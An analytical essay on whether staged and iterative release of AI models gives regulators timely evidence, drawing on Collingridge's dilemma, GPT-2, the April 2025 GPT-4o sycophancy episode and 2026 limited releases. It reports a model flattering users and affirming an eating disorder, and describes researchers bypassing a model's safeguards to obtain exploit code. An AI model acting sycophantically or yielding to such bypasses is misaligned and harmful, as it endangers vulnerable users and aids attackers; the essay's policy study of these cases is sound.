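# Does releasing AI systems in steps give regulators the evidence they need in time?

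## The dilemma, the proposed way out, and what regulators need to know

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They release one model, people use it for some months, and then they release a stronger one. Developers present this practice, known as iterative deployment, partly as a safety measure, since it involves using what they learn from each release to make the next one safer.

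A regulator who wants to restrict a use of AI or require a safeguard needs evidence that the problem is real and that the rule will help. If ordinary use reveals problems early and the regulator hears about them, it can act while compliance is still cheap. If the evidence comes late or stays inside the company, the regulator has to deal with a technology that millions of people and firms already rely on. Scholars of technology described this predicament decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

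### Collingridge's dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, who gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains, he started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: people must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

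One of Collingridge's examples was the motor car. In 1908 people could still easily change its design and use, but they could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or the drain on non-renewable fuels. By the time he wrote, those harms were well known, but the car had become very hard to change.

Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that the harm people noticed from motor traffic that year was dust. A speaker in the House of Lords complained of what it did to cottagers by the roadside, especially on Sunday afternoons, their only holiday. Motorists themselves admitted the nuisance, and a Royal Commission had found it beyond doubt. Legislators had good evidence about dust because it was immediately apparent to people standing next to the road, but early experience gave them no hint of the harms that would matter more.

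Collingridge calls the later stage entrenchment, when people, firms and institutions depend on a technology so much that changing it is slow and costly. This is partly because technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Change is also politically difficult because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues, groups with an interest in the technology's survival have formed around it by the time its effects are clear.

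Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people choose technologies under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He therefore worked on the other half of the problem, keeping technologies changeable. He recommended choices that are "corrigible", or easy to correct. If such a choice is wrong, people discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, it does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it takes little time or money.

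*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) collects the practical side of this advice. Collingridge favoured many small units over a few large ones, and several technical options over dependence on one. When the cost of a correction was unknown, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail. His warning signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital needs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He found these signs in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

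Croy's objection is that correctability costs money, and a developer must decide how much to spend on it. To decide, the developer needs some idea of how frequent and how grave the mistakes will be, which is the kind of forecast Collingridge ruled out. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew to look for it or had the means to. The objection is a good one, but limited. Croy argues that most technologies sit somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and that developers should keep at least some correctable options among those they pursue. An electric car in 1990 was new, yet people could forecast its effects far better than those of a car in 1908. A language model that closely resembles last year's model is in a similar position.

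Regulators have controlled new technologies better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success. Regulators handled pollution fairly well even when the technologies were new, because the harm travelled through flows of material and energy that scientists already understood. In nuclear power and civil aviation, where the danger was rare but terrible accidents, a modest number of competent operators built in layers of precaution and learned from small failures. Control has gone worse where the causal mechanism is newly discovered, where the risk depends heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI fits this description well.

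Even in the successful cases, regulation often came after the harm had begun. For example, countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts this as success only if nothing in nature collapses suddenly or irreversibly before the rules take effect.

### Release in steps as a way out

Iterative deployment resembles Collingridge's advice applied to software. The developer releases a system somewhat stronger than the last, sees what happens, repairs what it can and applies the lesson to the next release, rather than trying to predict everything that a very powerful system will do. If each step is small, the surprises should be small too, and the developer learns about them while change is still easy. A staged release, which gives a model to a restricted group first and widens access later, makes the first step smaller still. The second *International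 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, includes staged release among the ways a company can reduce risk.

This argument has some merit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it, which no one could do with the cars of 1908. But no one can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters. The argument also rests on two assumptions that need checking.

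Releasing AI systems in steps assumes that a step developers consider small, because it adds little capability, will also have a small effect on society. But the effect also depends on how many people use the system, and Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more. A modest upgrade that reaches so many people at once may not have a small effect. Withdrawing a model also does not by itself undo the habits, contracts and staffing decisions that have formed around it.

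The argument also depends on the regulator learning what the company learns. One way this fails is what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, in which a few experts dominate a field and others have trouble discovering their errors. He named it after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings established a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A similar difficulty can arise with AI companies even if they are not biased. They hold the records of what people ask their models to do and know what went wrong in development, and Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this information never leaves the company.

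### Five things a regulator may need to know

A regulator can have evidence of a risk and still not know enough to control it. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, controlling a risk requires knowing what the risk is, which activities influence it and by what mechanism, since otherwise nobody can tell which intervention would reduce it. It helps to separate five questions about the evidence from a product's release.

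1. Does the harm exist?
2. How common is it?
3. How severe is it?
4. Did AI cause it?
5. Which remedy works?

Each question needs different evidence. One confirmed case is enough to show that a harm exists. To find out how common it is, regulators need to know both the number of cases and the number of people who could have been affected. To judge its severity, someone has to follow the victims and learn what they lost. To show that AI caused the harm, an investigator needs a comparison with what would have happened without it. Finding a remedy requires either a trial or a sound understanding of the mechanism. The dust problem of 1908 shows that regulators can know a harm's cause without knowing how to fix it. Everyone agreed that dust was a nuisance and that cars caused it, but the Royal Commission could only name three things to try: changing the structure of the car, treating the roads,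 or regulating speed. The speaker who reported this to the Lords said he was no expert on the construction of motor cars and hoped that a colleague might help.

Fraud is a present-day example. Criminals use AI to write scam messages and clone voices. Bengio and colleagues describe such harms as well documented, but add that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. Release has therefore shown that this fraud happens, but has left largely open how common and how severe it is.

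Causation is even harder to establish. Phone scams existed before voice cloning, and some of today's victims would have lost their money to a human impersonator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to look at marginal risk, the risk that AI models add to what society already faced from earlier technologies such as search engines. Confirmed voice-cloning cases, however many are collected, do not measure that added risk. To prevent such fraud, the model's developer might refuse more requests, a watermark might mark the audio as synthetic, or a bank might hold suspicious payments for a day. These measures act at different points, and a report of how a victim lost the money may not show which of them would have stopped it.

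A regulator does not always need all five answers. If a remedy is cheap and easy to withdraw, knowing that the harm exists may be enough to justify trying it. But if a remedy would close down a popular product, people will reasonably ask how common the harm is and whether AI caused it. If we apply Collingridge's advice to regulation itself, the amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on how easily the regulation can be corrected.

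### What counts as "in time"

Evidence can be sound and still come too late. Three intervals stand between a harm and a decision about it. Detection delay runs from the start of the harm until someone able to recognise it does so. Reporting delay runs from that moment until a regulator hears of it. Decision time is what the regulator then needs to act. The evidence arrives in time if

detection delay + reporting delay + decision time < time until the choice is costly to reverse,

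where both sides count from the start of the harm.

In a hypothetical case, banks let AI voice agents accept payment instructions by telephone, and criminals begin to imitate customers. An investigator recognises the pattern after eight months, the regulator hears of it four months later, and a rule is ready twelve months after that, two years in total. If the banks closed their old call centres after eighteen months, the rule comes six months late, even though nobody was especially slow.

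Shortening one interval in the inequality may achieve nothing if another is long. A company that detects misuse within days, for example, helps the regulator only if it also reports the misuse. Decision time depends on which of the five questions the report has answered. A regulator who learns only that a harm exists must use decision time to look for the other answers. Legal scholars also speak of a "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. In terms of the inequality, this is a claim that decision time is long and hard to shorten.

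The time available for easy correction can also shrink. People begin to depend on a product when they adopt it, which may be well before it does any harm. If the harm starts only after adoption is far advanced, most of that time has passed before there is anything to detect. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other physical machines, describes a similar sequence from deployment to visibility to institutional response, but presents it as a possible order of events, not a universal one.

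"Costly to reverse" is a matter of degree, and two regulators may draw the line in different places. The definition also doesn't account for people harmed in the meantime, so evidence can come in time for a rule but too late for the first thousand victims. A government may judge that acceptable for scams, but it cannot accept it for a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens. Evidence from observed harm is then too late, however short the delays.

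### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call AI policy's version of Collingridge's problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective interventions if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's dilemma but differs on what happens when regulators act early. Collingridge's early regulator lacks the grounds to act at all, whereas the early regulator in the evidence dilemma can act but gets it wrong, and may then be unable to remove the rule because regulations also become entrenched. Accounts of the risk of waiting have varied too. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that waiting could "make mitigation impossible", for instance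 after a sudden leap in capabilities. Release in steps is least suited to that case because it relies on each step being small.

The severity of the dilemma depends partly on what counts as evidence. If only observed harm counts, regulators must wait until someone is hurt. Bommasani and colleagues reject that standard and would accept historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail. They point out that no one needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That is fair, but the physics of nuclear weapons is far better understood than the behaviour of AI models, so forecasts about AI deserve less confidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that regulators should begin with rules that produce evidence. They warn that too high a standard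 of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

Some developers accept part of this reasoning. Google DeepMind's plan for managing severe risks from very advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rules out an "observe and mitigate" policy for severe harms. But it defers certain risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. Google DeepMind expects that researchers will still foresee those risks before they materialise, as long as work on safety and security accelerates in parallel.

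## How releasing models in steps is meant to produce learning

For less severe harms, developers rely more on experience than on foresight. They intend to release a model, observe what happens as people use it, diagnose and fix any problems, and then repeat the process with the next release.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that observation can draw on, including data on how other firms build the model into their products and what people do with those products, and reports of incidents and impacts. A company that runs its own model collects records of use almost automatically, but it has to seek out information about what happened to people afterwards.

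### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI tried an early version of the loop in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) announced that the company would publish only a small version and withhold the full model, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. In May, OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" and began to publish larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delays left time to analyse risks and to use findings from the smaller models when deciding about the larger ones. The versions ranged from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), and the whole process took nine months.

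OpenAI's staff watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but those people showed little technical skill, and the talk had died down by mid-May. When the largest version came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues recognised that this was weak reassurance, because skilled groups with state backing were the most likely to have the means to misuse the model, and such groups do not make their plans on public forums.

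OpenAI learned more from experiments. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2. The scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI felt more comfortable releasing the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had given partners private access to the larger models, so none of this research depended on public use, and delaying the public release gave the partners time to do it.

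Toby Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, that watching a small model cannot reveal the misuses that matter most. Those are the misuses that only the large model allows, and they are the reason for holding it back. OpenAI also could not reverse any step, as with any open-weight model. It did not fully control the timetable either. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

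### What the GPT-3 interface showed

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, its next model, through an interface called an API. Customers' software sent requests to the model on OpenAI's computers, and nobody received a copy. Shevlane argues that this eased both halves of Collingridge's dilemma, since OpenAI could see what people did with the model and could cut off a harmful use. But he adds that banning a use it had previously allowed would disrupt paying customers, which gave OpenAI a reason to avoid doing so. He also points out that OpenAI could know that an application existed without knowing how it affected society.

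OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) provides some of the best evidence for the loop. The company had prepared for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malicious software. It caught hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spamming people about dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had not expected others to be so common.

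Experience also led OpenAI to reconsider its cap on the length of GPT-3's answers. It had set the cap because past influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot study of long-form writing and found that the cap had little effect on violations of its rules. Staff came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater danger. They probably could not have worked this out in advance.

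Still, the "hundreds of actors" were only those OpenAI caught, and the company did not say how many users it had checked or estimate how many it had missed. From the API, a regulator could learn that certain harms existed but not how common they were. OpenAI acknowledged that its internal studies of social impact had often "raised more questions than answers". It knew of copywriters who had become more productive and of some displaced jobs, but it lacked a good understanding of the net effect on work.

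### From a practice to a theory of safety

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for releasing models in steps on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", with weaker versions deployed first so that people would have more than one chance to get it right. He wrote that a gradual transition would also give policymakers time to understand the technology and put regulation in place. He favoured independent audits before release and thought that major governments should have insight into very large training runs, but he did not explain how lessons from everyday use would reach them. He also wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

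Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a theory of why the loop should work. OpenAI now believed that it lived in a "continuous" world, where AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. In that world, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In a "discontinuous" world, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, and developers can only practice for it by treating today's weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI said that it had taken this second approach when it withheld GPT-2.

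Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected to this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as calling that release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of the caution rested on the idea that AGI would come suddenly.

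The 2019 documents mostly support him. Solaiman and colleagues, including Brundage, justified the delay by citing the risk of misuse and the value of learning from smaller models. OpenAI's later account fits the first announcement somewhat better, since the company had not yet published a plan to release the rest, but that announcement also gave misuse as the reason.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. If people remember the caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a later model will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the rule will be "otherwise, just keep shipping". The standard of proof would then be highest just before a release, when there is the least evidence from use.

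Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, has since said it is hard to know at what scale imagined risks will arrive and how severe they will be. In remarks quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he calls this a big problem for anyone who uses such risks to justify policy today. But this uncertainty is also a reason to take small, reversible steps. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for current models on the condition that developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

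### The flattering update of April 2025

An episode from April 2025 shows the loop working close to its best, but also some of its faults. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

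OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal, a score that steers training towards some answers, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers because people sometimes prefer them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

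OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Results looked good in its standard evaluations and in its A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company measures how they respond. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process tracked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over their impressions.

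OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and that managers approved it because users came back more often. If that is right, OpenAI had detected the problem before release, and its mistake was deciding to release the model anyway.

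Users exposed ChatGPT's sycophancy within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. In one case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

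The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for about five days, from the first release to the end of the rollback.

OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. OpenAI applied the lesson to its next major model, GPT-5, as well. The *GPT-5 System Card*, released with the model in August, lists reduced sycophancy among the advances.

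The quick repair did not fix the whole problem, however. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that in March, before the update, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI restored the March version, which according to The Decoder had its own problems with sycophancy. Users may have caught the April version so quickly because it differed sharply from what they had used the week before, a contrast that a slowly growing fault would not have offered.

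### What the loop needs

A lesson from one model helps with the next only if the two models are similar. GPT-4o easily met this condition because OpenAI was comparing two versions of the same model. The condition is harder to meet across generations, and OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes, and that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. A developer may not discover an important difference until people are using the model.

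The harm must also be visible to someone who can report it to the company. A user can see a model's flattery on their own screen and prove it with a screenshot. But a copywriter who loses a client to GPT-3 does not appear in OpenAI's records.

Even visible harm goes unnoticed when no one has a reason to look for it. OpenAI first looked for political disinformation because that was what it feared, and in April 2025 it measured how much people liked the new model, which flattery tends to increase. User feedback can also do harm when it goes straight into training. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that user signals can act as an opaque reward function that conflicts with the goals of safety training. The thumbs-up ratings seem to have had roughly this effect on the April 2025 model.

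Errors must also be reversible, as the April update was. A leak of a model's weights is not. Before publishing the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, Stability AI offered the model on its own servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later. Even a complete rollback does not undo the harm to a person whom the model encouraged to stop eating.

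The last condition is that lessons arrive before the next release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. By its own count, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, a study that followed users for a year would report on a model several versions old. Some of the work on vulnerable users also came late. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance in October 2025, about six months after the update that made GPT-4o more flattering and two months after GPT-5.

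The need for time to study each model conflicts with the need for successive models to be similar. Frequent small releases keep models similar but leave little time for study, while long gaps allow proper research but tend to produce bigger differences between models. A developer can ease the conflict by testing faster, but a week of testing cannot show how a product affects people over a year.

### The regulator's place in the loop

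A company can complete every step of the loop without telling a regulator anything. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It published its detailed explanation on 2 May, a week after completing the rollout. A regulator who read it would have learned that the fault existed, what had probably caused it and how OpenAI had fixed it, but not how many people the fault had harmed or how badly.

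*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, help decide who receives early access to a model. Usually the developer decides, and researchers may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. In its first GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI urged governments to monitor the spread and social effects of AI more systematically. This would give them evidence that does not depend on a company's willingness to publish.

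## What a limited release can and cannot show

A limited release, the first step of a staged one, contains the damage if a new model turns out to be dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6, largely because both models were so good at finding weaknesses in software. It is hard to say how much anyone learned from the two releases, because neither company set up its release as an experiment.

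### How an experiment differs from a release

A well-run experiment has four features that most releases lack. Before it begins, the researchers decide which outcomes they will measure and what results would make them stop early. They compare people who receive the treatment with similar people who do not. Someone without a stake in the result analyses the data.

It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a limited release that lacks measures chosen in advance, a comparison group and a stopping rule. A company that watches a new model for two weeks will collect thousands of observations, and if it has not said beforehand which ones matter, it can pick out the encouraging ones. If a bank adopts the model and its fraud losses rise, the model may be at fault, or fraud may be rising at every bank. Regulators can only tell which by comparing the bank with others. A stopping rule helps because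 people are good at explaining away bad news when a launch is close.

Having one of the four is not enough. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update had a comparison group but did not measure flattery.

### Medicines before and after approval

Drug approval includes all four features, though imperfectly. In the United States, phase 1 trials test a drug on roughly 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test it on up to several hundred patients to look for signs that it works and for common side effects. Phase 3 trials usually involve between 300 and 3,000 patients, normally assigned at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Before the trial, the company names the main outcomes it will measure. In many large trials, an independent board reviews interim results and can recommend stopping. The company pays for the trial, but reviewers at the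 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examine the data themselves before the drug goes on sale. Monitoring continues for as long as the drug is sold, because regulators know the trials will have missed something.

Clinical trials of troglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Rezulin, did not reveal the risk of liver failure. None of the 2,510 patients who took it in trials suffered liver failure, and the FDA approved it in January 1997. By the end of that year, doctors were reporting cases, and the company selling the drug in Britain withdrew it there in December. The FDA instead added warnings and advised regular liver tests. The American manufacturer withdrew the drug in March 2000, after about 1.9 million Americans had taken it. FDA staff counted 94 reported cases of liver failure, or about one for every 20,000 patients. Doctors do not report every case, so the true rate was probably higher.

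At a rate of one case in 20,000, trials with 2,510 patients had only about a 12% chance of including even one case, so careful researchers could still have missed the problem. But 1.9% of patients who took the drug had a liver enzyme at more than three times the normal limit, compared with 0.6% of those on placebo. A trial that is too small to show a rare disaster can still show a more common warning sign, if the researchers measure it and have a comparison group.

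### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out what the absence of cases means. Suppose each user has the same chance *p* of suffering some harm, independently of the others. The chance that *n* users show no case at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with seeing nothing, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

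*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if none of *n* users has a given harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. For liver failure with troglitazone, the bound was 3/2,510, or about 0.12%. At that rate, 1.9 million patients would have had nearly 2,300 cases.

Suppose that 10,000 people try an AI model and none of them comes to serious harm. Under the rule, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 0.03%. If a billion people then use the model, that rate would mean 300,000 people harmed. The true number may be zero, but the trial cannot rule out 300,000. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a developer would need three million users without a case, which is too many for a limited release.

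The calculation also favors the developer, because it assumes that someone notices every case and that users are independent. If observers would catch only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. And 10,000 employees of one bank work behind the same security controls and under the same rules, so they provide much less information than 10,000 unconnected people.

The assumption most likely to fail is that later users will resemble early ones. The bound holds only for people like those in the trial, and adding more of the same kind of people does not help. Developers choose early users they trust, so a limited release leaves out the criminals who most worry regulators. OpenAI faced a version of this problem with GPT-2. Misuse also doesn't happen at a steady rate. Once one attacker finds a way around a model's safeguards and shares it, many others can use it the next day.

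A release to a small group can reveal problems that are common and quick to appear. If safeguards wrongly interrupt 2% of legitimate requests, 10,000 such requests will produce about 200 examples. Some harms appear only when a large share of people use AI, so even a well-designed small trial cannot show them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair their software before other companies built similar models.

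Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. The report would mostly be about software, but wider access would depend on whether safeguards could stop attackers from misusing such a model. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

In an initial update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it flagged there as high or critical. Independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved the rating. From these results, Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity, which is right only if the flaws checked were typical of the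 rest.

The release lacked a proper comparison group, but some of its results were informative without one. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Mozilla may also have looked harder the second time, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

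The release also showed that finding software flaws had become easy, but there were too few people to check and fix them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to its maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A regulator could use this finding, which a laboratory test of the model would not have produced.

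Outsiders had trouble checking the rest. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But the danger that justified the limited release also prevented independent analysis of its results. Five months after the launch, the security vendor VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which 202 (0.8%) had confirmed fixes, but most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 that had reached them and were still considered valid.

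### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic widened access in two steps. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had not yet developed the highly robust safeguards that general access would need. One week later, and nine weeks after the first announcement, it declared its safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This model was of the same class but had filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model.

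The work may have been nearly complete on 2 June, and a company has reasons not to announce a product early. But an outsider could not tell what result had changed the answer. The evidence Anthropic published came from people paid or invited to attack the safeguards. In over 1,000 hours of testing under a bug bounty, nobody found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Partial progress is a warning sign, as raised liver enzymes were in the troglitazone trials. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how much progress would have delayed the launch.

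On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic then ran the missing comparison with other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the bypass added little to what attackers could already do.

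Anthropic and the US government had not agreed in advance how serious a bypass would have to be to stop the release. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government had evidently judged otherwise, but its letter gave no details of its concern. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

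Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses on how much capability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to discover. The developer would have to start on a repair when a bypass gets the most severe score. The scale could become a stopping rule if it included a score at which the developer must withdraw the model.

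Mythos models without the full safeguards have stayed restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that by November 2026 vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for access, but the public could not.

### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was suspended, the US government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI put it more mildly in public, saying that it had shared the participants' names with the government.

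The preview ran for 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* says only invited organisations with an OpenAI account representative could take part, nobody could apply, and the model was not available in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say how many organisations it had invited. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners had access through Amazon's cloud service.

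OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists two questions the company wanted to answer: whether the safeguards constrained misuse, and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. The preview was well suited to the second question, because unnecessary blocks and delays are frequent and annoy people at once, and the partners could report them to their account representatives. It was a poor way to study misuse, because OpenAI had invited organisations it trusted and the government knew who they were. Good behaviour from 20 such partners would reveal almost nothing about how criminals would use the model. For evidence on misuse, OpenAI relied on hired experts and on automated attacks, which used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

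The decision to end the preview is even harder to reconstruct. On the first day, OpenAI expected general release "in the coming weeks". McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that the company hoped to go ahead if everything went well, but OpenAI did not publicly define what that meant. The Department of Commerce approved the release after further testing, according to an Axios report cited in Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The process may have made GPT-5.6 safer, but other developers and regulators cannot learn from the changes without knowing what they were.

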